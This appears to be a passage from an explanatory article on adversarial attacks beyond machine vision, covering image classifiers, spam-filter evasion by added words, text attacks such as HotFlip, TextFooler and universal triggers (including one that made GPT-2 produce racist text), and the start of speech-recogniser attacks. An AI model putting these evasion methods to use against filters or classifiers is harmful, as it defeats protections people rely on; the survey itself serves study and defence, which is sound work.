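# Adversarial attacks on text, speech, control and Go systems, and the claim that the weakness was specific to machine vision

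## What adversarial inputs are, and the claim that they are a defect of machine vision

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a machine-learning system err. In the standard example, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that had recognised the panda now classifies it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers described the effect in 2013 in modern neural networks that recognise objects in pictures, and pictures remain the most studied case.

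That history allowed two readings. The narrow-defect reading is that adversarial vulnerability is a local fault of one kind of system, chiefly the image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to a category such as "panda". The general reading is that systems trained for good average performance tend to have exploitable failures in any domain. Which reading is right matters to anyone who relies on a spam filter, a voice assistant or a robot controller.

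Early papers used the term "adversarial example" only for slightly changed versions of inputs that a system had handled correctly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) widened it to any input that an attacker intentionally designs to cause a mistake. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term and co-wrote that post, explained the consequences of the wider definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The attacker need not start from a clean input, so a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag counts because Goodfellow took it to confuse a vision model. The system's output is judged by whether it is correct, not by whether it matches human perception, since people fall for illusions too. An attack may also fail, so it makes sense to speak of a system's error rate on adversarial inputs. A perturbation is a change to an existing input, which attackers usually keep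 small by some measure.

### The discovery in image classifiers

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations. Training tunes its adjustable numbers, the weights, on labelled examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for a network's mistakes as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss measures how far the network's output is from l, and adjusted the constant c until the network assigned l.

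The method worked on every picture tried in every network studied. For AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065, and the network labelled all the altered pictures in the published sample "ostrich". Random noise did far less harm. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations chosen by the method, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

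Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "blind spots" in deep neural networks, meaning networks with several layers of operations. But their measurements did not fit well with the emphasis on depth. They also attacked linear classifiers, which have no intermediate layers, and one of these failed on every digit at an average distortion of 0.062, close to the 0.065 needed for the most accurate two-layer network.

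### The linear argument

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, which are easy to manipulate when they have many inputs. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

A linear classifier multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score, s = Σwᵢxᵢ. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, this raises the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

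Andrej Karpathy's 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example of this with ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The original score is −3, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts to a 5% probability for the class in question. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 10 × 0.5 = 5, bringing the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

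A change of 0.5 is not tiny when the inputs run from −4 to 5, but smaller changes are enough when there are more inputs. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If the average absolute weight is 0.05, a change of 0.01 in each number shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.05 × 12,288, or about 6.1. That raises a score of −3 to just above 3, and the probability from 5% to about 96%. Random noise is a poor attack because most of the changes cancel. If the attacker picked the signs at random and the weights were equal in size, the typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.05 × √12,288, or about 0.06, which is about a hundredth as much.

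For a network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the network's error changes as each input changes. This gives the fast gradient sign method, η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where η is the perturbation, J the training loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The method takes one gradient computation. For the panda picture, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues produced error rates of 99.9% in a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% in a deep maxout network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored reference points, was a partial exception. It erred on 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

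The numbers xᵢ in this derivation could be pixels, word counts in an email, samples of a sound wave or readings from a robot's joints. The argument assumes that there are many inputs, that an attacker can nudge each of them, and that the score responds roughly linearly. But nobody can shift a word by 0.01 or move a Go stone by a fraction of a square, and a program that searches through future moves does more than compute one score. The argument therefore shows that vulnerability does not require images or a deep network, but it does not show that every text model or game player is vulnerable.

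Some measurements of deep networks also count against the linear explanation. Many of these networks divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the output is exactly linear. If linearity were the whole cause, a picture and its attacked copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the direction of attack than along a random direction. The attack still works, and the arithmetic still holds for linear models, but these findings remove the simplest reason for extending it to deep networks. Theorists have kept working on the cause, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns a network design long standard for images. Because the mechanism isn't settled, the case that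 the weakness extends beyond vision has to come mostly from experiments in other domains.

### Access, transfer and adversarial training

Those experiments differ in how much the attacker (the adversary) can see of the system under attack (the victim). With white-box access, the adversary can see the victim's weights and compute gradients directly, as in the image experiments above. With gray-box access, the adversary can query the victim's network but can't see its weights. With black-box access, the adversary can observe only the system's normal behaviour, as any user could.

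Papers define these levels of access differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses "gray-box" for an adversary who typically knows the kind of model and the features it reads, but not its training data or weights. Its "black-box" adversary can still send queries and receive labels or confidence scores. Goodfellow complained in 2018 that papers used "black box" for very different amounts of access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since issued a standard vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), but success rates from different papers are still comparable only when the attackers had the same access.

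An attacker without access to a system's weights can often fool it with inputs built to fool another system, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations with an average size of 0.1 against a linear digit classifier, then fed the perturbed digits to a two-layer network. The network misclassified 35.9% of them, while random noise of the same size caused no errors. Across their pairs of models, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

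Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to different models learning similar things from the same task. In their test, when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both erred on an input, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use full access to it to build adversarial inputs, and try those inputs on the real target. They are more likely to work if they fool several substitutes at once. In an experiment by other researchers, whose results Goodfellow reproduces, images were built to fool four networks, and a fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly.

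The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on each ordinary input and the loss on its attacked copy equally, and generated new attacks against the current weights throughout training. This cut the deep network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when it erred was still 81.4%.

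The improvement holds best against the kind of attack used in training. Goodfellow reported in 2018 that other attack methods using more computation broke that early defence, and that even the strongest later models withstood only perturbations within the size limit their developers had chosen. OpenAI described another problem, gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient from the attacker without correcting the model's mistakes, so attacks developed on a substitute model still succeed. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who specialises in breaking defences, gives an example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a leading security conference kept about 92% accuracy on clean images. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%. This worried Carlini because researchers know more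 about testing image classifiers than about any other part of the field. Defences that look sound in less studied domains deserve at least as much suspicion.

### Three narrow readings and a general one

The claim that adversarial inputs exploit a narrow defect has three versions, and evidence against one may not refute the others. The vision version, which is the strictest, is that only image models have the defect. The perception version is that any model that turns raw sensory signals into labels has it, but systems that plan or reason do not. The immaturity version is that weak systems in any domain have it, and that it disappears once a system is better than people at its task.

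The table shows what each reading predicts. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a trained agent uses to choose its actions.

| Reading | Text classifiers | Speech recognisers | Control policies | Superhuman game players | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision version | Robust | Robust | Robust, unless they read images | Robust | A comparable weakness in a system that takes no images |
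| Perception version | Robust, since words are symbols | Vulnerable | Vulnerable through raw sensor data, otherwise robust | Robust | A comparable weakness in a system that reads symbols or plans ahead |
| Immaturity version | Vulnerable until better than people | Vulnerable until better than people | Vulnerable until better than people | Robust | A repeatable way to defeat a system that outperforms the best people |
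| General reading | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Ordinary training that yields systems able to withstand determined attackers in several domains |

Some cases are less clear evidence against the vision claim than they look. An agent that plays a video game from the pixels on the screen is a control policy with an image model inside it, so a successful attack on its pixels is consistent with the claim that the weakness is specific to vision. Go programs receive a board position rather than a photograph, but many process it with convolutional networks. A defender of the claim could blame that design instead, but the claim would then no longer be about vision. An opponent who wins at Go by legal moves also hasn't perturbed any input, so someone who reserves "adversarial example" for imperceptible changes may deny that this is the same phenomenon. The wider definition covers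 both, but it leaves open whether they share a cause.

The immaturity version of the claim had a difficulty from the start, because the weakness became conspicuous as average performance became good. According to a lecture by Goodfellow, most researchers had little interest in adversarial examples while image recognition was poor, because mistakes were normal. The examples became surprising around 2013, when programs began to match people on several benchmarks. This does not refute the claim, since Goodfellow also warns that those benchmarks made the programs look better than they were compared with people. The test pictures were tidy, and people are bad at some of the categories, such as obscure breeds of wild dog.

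Stated loosely, the general reading has the opposite problem of being almost impossible to refute. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that a clever adversary can also fool hand-written rules and human judges. They treated adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. That is plausible, but any system that makes mistakes has inputs an adversary could exploit. The general reading is substantial only if it means that adversaries can find the failures with reasonable effort and repeat them at will, and that the failures are much worse than the system's average performance would suggest.

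### Who held which reading

Several researchers argued early on that the weakness was general. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that people had often taken the results for a flaw in deep networks in particular, although linear classifiers had the same problem. In January 2015 Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, protested in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws* that the press was sensationalising a weakness shared by nearly all machine-learning methods. Lipton also thought that an attacker would need access to the model, which the evidence on transfer already contradicted. Karpathy was the most explicit about domains. In his post that March, he called the results "not specific to images", named speech recognition as another area with the same core flaw, and attributed the contrary impression to confusion among laymen. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*,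 published in July, included a list of myths, one of which was that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods.

Biggio and Roli objected to the growing number of papers that dated the field from 2014. They pointed out that researchers had tricked linear spam filters in 2004, nine years before the work on image networks, by making a few chosen changes to the wording of emails. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues stated that the idea of an adversarial example was not specific to neural networks or to machine learning.

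Some of these claims went beyond the evidence available at the time. Karpathy gave no experiment to support the remark about speech, and said that nobody seemed to have confirmed the attack empirically on random forests, a family of non-neural methods. In June 2018 Goodfellow was still urging researchers to study more problems other than vision.

There is very little first-hand support for the narrow view. None of these authors defends the vision version, and those who mention a narrow view report it as other people's mistake. The belief they describe is mostly about deep learning, and only Karpathy's post clearly implies that some people thought the problem was confined to images. Vision dominated the literature, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) surveyed only that field, but covering one field doesn't imply that others are safe. The record from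 these years contains even less support for the perception and immaturity versions.

The remaining testimony is a recollection from Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind a later attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program that loses to an adversary amateurs can beat. Gleave recalled that when the project began, about half the people who offered opinions thought the team was extremely unlikely to find such a flaw. The other half thought such flaws obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. Both camps were usually very confident. Gleave leaned towards expecting a flaw but was unsure how hard it would be to find, and later regretted not having run even an informal survey. The split therefore rests on one person's memory, with no names or exact count, but it does concern what people expected of a superhuman system before the result was known.

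A commenter in the same discussion supposed that many people in 2015 would have accepted that such exploits were possible against image classifiers but ruled them out against agents that play against each other, or against vastly superhuman Go systems. This closely matches the perception and immaturity versions of the claim, but the commenter was guessing, after the Go result, what people would have said.

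## Text classifiers: from spam filters to neural reading models

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Spam filters were among the first learned classifiers to face opponents who had money at stake. Spammers disguised telltale words with symbols, writing "vi@gra" for "viagra", and padded their messages with words common in ordinary mail. These filters process text, so their history is a direct test of the claim that only image models are vulnerable.

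### Spam filters and added words

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight. The weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word found in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, for example, has a weight of ln 8, or about 2.1. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

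Suppose a toy filter knows six words and blocks any message that scores above 0. Its weights are 2.1 for "prize", 1.2 for "claim", 0.9 for "free", −1.9 for "meeting", −1.4 for "attached" and −1.1 for "Thursday". A spam message contains "prize", "claim" and "free", and the spammer adds the other three words one at a time. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the logistic function converts each score to a probability of spam.

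| Words in the message | Score | Probability of spam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim, free, prize | 4.2 | 98.5% | Blocked |
| the same, plus "meeting" | 2.3 | 90.9% | Blocked |
| the same, plus "attached" | 0.9 | 71.1% | Blocked |
| the same, plus "Thursday" | −0.2 | 45.0% | Delivered |

The message gets past the filter, and the recipient can still read the offer. The effects of the changes add up as in the linear argument about images, except that three inputs change completely, from absent to present, instead of thousands changing slightly. A large vocabulary helps the spammer because it contains more words with strongly negative weights.

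In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who knows its weights. The adversary lost one unit for each word it added and gained 20 for each spam message delivered, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, the filter missed 408.

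Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that allows for the adversary's best strategy. For each message, it estimates how likely it is that a spammer disguised a more obvious message. This filter missed 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack and 164 under the synonym attack, with at most one false alarm. But it had to know the adversary's costs and method. When the two sides took turns adapting to each other, they never reached an equilibrium. Words that spammers overused became suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

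Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much that protects the filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but its training chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then measured how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through.

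Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already using them. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in public collections of spam worked much better, and attackers could find them without any contact with the filter.

An attacker who could send test messages did even better. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes it one word at a time, removing its words and adding words from a spam message, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie just on either side of the threshold. The attacker then tests each dictionary word by adding it to the blocked version. Any word that gets the message delivered must have a negative weight. A longer procedure also ranks these words to find the strongest.

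| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words added (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best word list made without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lowd and Meek thought that even 100,000 test messages would be worth sending if the resulting list got 10 million emails past a filter.

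The maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms. But it was much easier to defeat once the attacker could test words, because it relied heavily on a few of them. Its most negative word provided 63% of the change needed to disguise a typical blocked message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Performance on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to performance under attack, in a model that did not process images and had no hidden layers.

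Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. After they retrained the filters on attacked messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. This works only if the filter's owners can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed but did not test.

Nonlinear classifiers were also vulnerable, although the spam results had encouraged the view that the weakness was specific to linear ones. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 test of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive attack its developers could devise succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. The developers credited the detector's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear models. Biggio and other researchers then evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by following their gradients. The PDF detector's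 developers later used that attack and found that such detectors were vulnerable. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack, which also matters for the later dispute about text.

### Changing characters and words

An attacker can change a pixel too slightly for a person to notice, but changing text means replacing a letter or word, which a reader can see. Adversarial text is therefore harder to find, because the attacker can't simply take a small step along the gradient. Success is also harder to define, because some changes, such as replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review, should change the classifier's answer.

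*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) solved the problem of finding which characters to swap when attacking networks that read text one character at a time. Such a network receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing the letter a with b moves the 1 to another position. If J is the network's loss, the estimated effect of the swap is ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a, the difference between the gradients at the two positions. One gradient computation gives an estimate for every possible swap in the text. The gradients only approximate the effect of a whole swap, but well enough to rank the candidates. The attack then builds a sequence of swaps, keeping the ten most promising sequences at each step.

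The target network sorted news items into four topics and misclassified 8.27% of unaltered items. In one item, about a township's 100th birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's answer from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the network give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of items. When the wrong answer needed only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

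Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps that produced a non-word, so that a typo would not turn one real word into another. They asked crowd workers to classify 600 items, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. Readers could see the typos but were hardly misled by them, so the network was misclassifying text that people could still classify correctly.

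Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly improved accuracy on clean text. The rate stayed high partly because training used a faster, weaker version of the attack than the test did.

The same method worked poorly on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is favourable, and replaced a word only with one that was close in meaning and had the same part of speech. They found 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the sentences the classifier had got right.

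Two years later a more permissive method reported far higher rates. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which works in the following steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms. It finds them with word vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings lie close together.
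3. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, and those that change the whole sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word.

TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights. That is gray-box access, although Jin and colleagues call it black-box.

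The main target was BERT, a network that its developers had trained on a large body of general text and others adapted to particular tasks. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on long film reviews by changing 6.1% of the words, and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp business reviews by changing 13.9%. The attack's success depended heavily on which words it changed. On a set of single-sentence film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when Jin and colleagues picked the most important words, but only to 68.3% when they picked words at random.

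Jin and colleagues also had human judges check the altered text. On 100 film-review sentences, the judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. They rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). Those sentences came from an attack on an older type of network, not on BERT. The researchers also acknowledged some bad substitutions, such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaced "shows".

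### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

Other researchers soon argued that bad substitutions were common enough to explain most of the reported success. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested TextFooler and a second synonym attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). The second attack produces successive generations of altered texts and keeps the most damaging. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new version as negative, as many people would.

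Morris and colleagues asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning of a passage, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70, both well below 4, the score for "agree". In 50% of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Judges who saw a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

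The low scores conflict with Jin and colleagues' human checks, at least partly because the questions were worded differently. Jin and colleagues asked whether two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argued that people may call two passages similar just because few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

They then used human ratings to set stricter limits and ran TextFooler's search again. The new version required much closer synonyms and greater similarity between whole sentences, and it rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. Judges now agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded against BERT. The last column shows the rate with only the stricter synonym limit removed.

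| Task | Original TextFooler | Stricter limits | Stricter limits, without the one on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| Inference from image captions (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| Inference from varied texts (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

Most of the original attack's success therefore depended on words that were not close synonyms. The automatic score for whole sentences did little to catch them, even at its stricter setting. A better search did not restore the high success rates. On single-sentence reviews under the strict limits, the breeding method succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, and needed over 40 times as many queries.

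*BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) went further and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four word-substitution methods did not preserve meaning. Crowd workers rated single substitutions in context on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. The paper counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5. TextFooler did best, with 24% of its substitutions valid. An attack usually changes several words, and the paper counted it as valid only if every change was. If each change has a 24% chance of being valid, two changes are both valid about 6% of the time and three about 1%. Averaged over the number of words that TextFooler actually changed, the estimated share of valid attacks was about 4%.

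This calculation treats the substitutions in a sentence as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues argued that the true share of valid attacks was probably even lower, because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several odd words. But their standard is stricter than the definition of an adversarial input requires. A review with a poor synonym can still be obviously negative, and a classifier that calls it positive is wrong. The substitutions only need to preserve the correct label, and the 92% agreement in Jin and colleagues' check suggests that they often do. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), however, found that most of the attacks it examined did not properly preserve the original label and that their language was often unnatural. The evidence doesn't settle how many of the successful attacks caused genuine errors, so the 80% to 95% success rates should not be read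 as error rates.

Hauser and colleagues also proposed a defence. They trained BERT on texts with randomly substituted words. To classify a new text, they made eight copies with different random substitutions and added up the classifier's outputs for them. On news items, this reduced TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 3.93%, while accuracy on clean text fell by less than one percentage point. This result applies to existing attacks, not to new ones designed to defeat the defence. The PDF detector is one reason for caution. Lowd and Meek had already pointed out another, which is that an attacker can average out a filter's random behaviour by sending more queries.

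The strict attacks still caused real failures. Changing "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack changed BERT's classification from negative to positive. But such failures were uncommon. A classifier with 97% accuracy on Yelp reviews would still be right about 92% of the time if an attacker could change 5.3% of its correct answers, a far smaller drop than those seen in image classifiers. Morris and colleagues concluded that language models were relatively robust to existing synonym attacks if the changes had to preserve meaning and grammar, but they left open how well BERT would handle attacks that rephrase whole sentences.

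### Adding text and leaving the original alone

The objection about meaning has much less force against attacks that only add text. The clearest case predates both TextFooler and the dispute. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked programs that read a Wikipedia paragraph and answer questions about it by picking out a span of its text. The questions came from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The best program scored 84.7 on F1, a measure of the overlap between an answer and the correct one, compared with 91.2 for people.

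Jia and Liang's main attack adds one misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph. The attack first replaces key words in the question to change its meaning. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", for example, "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then combines the altered question with a fake answer of roughly the right type, taken from a fixed list, to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The attack uses whichever of up to five approved versions produces the program's worst answer.

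Across sixteen published programs, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang used only four of the sixteen while developing the attack, so its success against the other twelve shows that it was not tailored to particular designs. One of those twelve was a logistic regression model, which is not a deep network, and its score fell from 50.4 to 23.2. A second attack added ten words of gibberish, chosen by repeatedly querying the program. It reduced the average for the four development programs from 75.7 to 6.7.

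People were much less affected. For a fair comparison, Jia and Liang also tested a version that adds a randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the program. Under this version, human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2, while the sixteen programs averaged 46.6. When the programs erred under the main attack, their answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people, so most human errors were ordinary mistakes. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one program's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could reasonably count as an answer.

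An image classifier is oversensitive, because its answer changes when nothing important in the picture has changed. The reading programs had the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang called overstability. The programs treated a sentence that shared many words with the question as an answer to it, even after an important word had changed. This would explain why they did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph word for word, and when it was short, since changing one word of a short question leaves little overlap.

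Retraining gave only narrow protection. When Jia and Liang retrained one program on paragraphs with added sentences, its score under the main attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the misleading sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained program scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

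Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short phrase, which they called a trigger, that would work on almost any input. The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It uses gradients, much as HotFlip does, to estimate which replacement words would move the batch furthest towards the wrong label, and repeats until the trigger stops improving. An attacker needs white-box access to some model to find a trigger, but needs no access to use it.

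For a sentiment classifier, the search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to the start of positive film reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express sentiment, so the trigger could not insert a negative opinion. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

Single words had an even larger effect on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one classifier labelled 99.43% of true entailments as contradictions. "Nobody" arguably changes the meaning of the sentence, but "championship" hardly does, and it still reduced accuracy on entailments from about 90% to below 1% in three classifiers, one of which was not used in the search.

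The inference triggers worked because the classifiers had learned to treat words such as "nobody" as evidence of contradiction. In the training data, these words occurred mostly in sentences labelled as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues could build attacks directly from such statistics. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked", the words most strongly associated with contradiction, reduced one model's accuracy on entailments to below 4%. As in the spam case, a few words had too much weight. Simple word associations did not explain the triggers for reading programs in the same way.

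How well triggers transferred to other programs varied widely between tasks. A trigger designed to make a reading program answer "new york" to any "where" question succeeded 46.7% of the time on the program used in the search but less than 10% of the time on three others. Searching against two programs at once raised the highest of those three rates to 30.7%. Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger that made GPT-2, an early text-generating model, produce racist text, an early example of the kind of attack later used on chat assistants.

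"Zoning tapping fiennes" is gibberish, so a simple check for unnatural text might catch it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported triggers that worked and looked natural to people, and concluded that attacks could be harder to detect than researchers had thought. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also set out to generate natural triggers for sentiment classifiers, and to make the classifiers more robust by retraining them on those triggers.

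This recent work shows that researchers do not regard the problem as solved, but it provides little evidence of how often the text classifiers now in use would fail. The detailed attack success rates for neural classifiers come from BERT and older systems, so they show that the weakness existed outside vision but not how large it is today.

### The vision and perception versions

These results contradict the claim that the weakness was specific to machine vision. Spam filters, which processed no images, failed completely under attack, and adding one sentence cut reading programs' scores by about half. Neither result depends on the quality of TextFooler's synonyms. Restricting the claim to imperceptible changes would only make it true by definition, because text does not allow such changes.

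The perception version, which exempts systems that read symbols, holds up only a little better. The character attacks are the weakest evidence against it, since a stream of letters is arguably the closest thing in text to raw input. But the spam filters and most of the reading programs worked with whole words, and attacks still fooled them. The synonym results give the perception version limited support. When attackers had to preserve meaning, they had far fewer options because words are discrete, and BERT withstood most attempts.

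A defender of the claim can still argue that all these systems were shallow pattern-matchers and that a system that really reasons or plans would be safe. Jia and Liang's diagnosis, that the programs were matching words instead of reading, gives this some support. But this argument separates shallow from deep processing rather than perception from symbols, and testing it requires a system that acts or plans. The reading programs also can't be used to test whether the weakness came from immaturity, because they were still worse than people at the task.

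## Speech recognisers

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Voice assistants rely on speech recognisers to take commands, and online platforms can use them to caption videos or find hate speech. Karpathy suggested in 2015 that speech recognisers shared the flaw of image classifiers, and later experiments tested this. A sound wave is a natural target because, unlike text, it is a continuous signal that an attacker can alter slightly at every point.

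### From a waveform to a sentence

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the sound wave, usually 16,000 per second. DeepSpeech, a recogniser that researchers have often attacked, processes them in three steps. First, it uses a fixed formula to cut the recording into 50 frames per second and measure the strength of different frequencies in each frame. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then assigns a probability to each letter, a space and a blank. Finally, a decoder searches for the text that best fits these probabilities.

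People speak at different speeds, so the training data give the words of a recording but not the frames in which each letter occurs. DeepSpeech handles this with a rule that merges repeated characters and then removes blanks. Many frame-by-frame sequences therefore produce the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. Suppose a toy recogniser produces these probabilities for a recording of three frames:

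| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five sequences produce "no", with a dash marking the blank: nno, noo, no–, n–o and –no. Their probabilities are 0.126, 0.210, 0.105, 0.084 and 0.036, which add up to 0.561. The same calculation gives "on" a probability of 0.029. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of a text's total probability, which is 0.58 for "no" and 3.54 for "on". Developers train the network to make the loss small for the correct text. An attacker who wants the transcript to read "on" changes the sound to make the loss small for "on".

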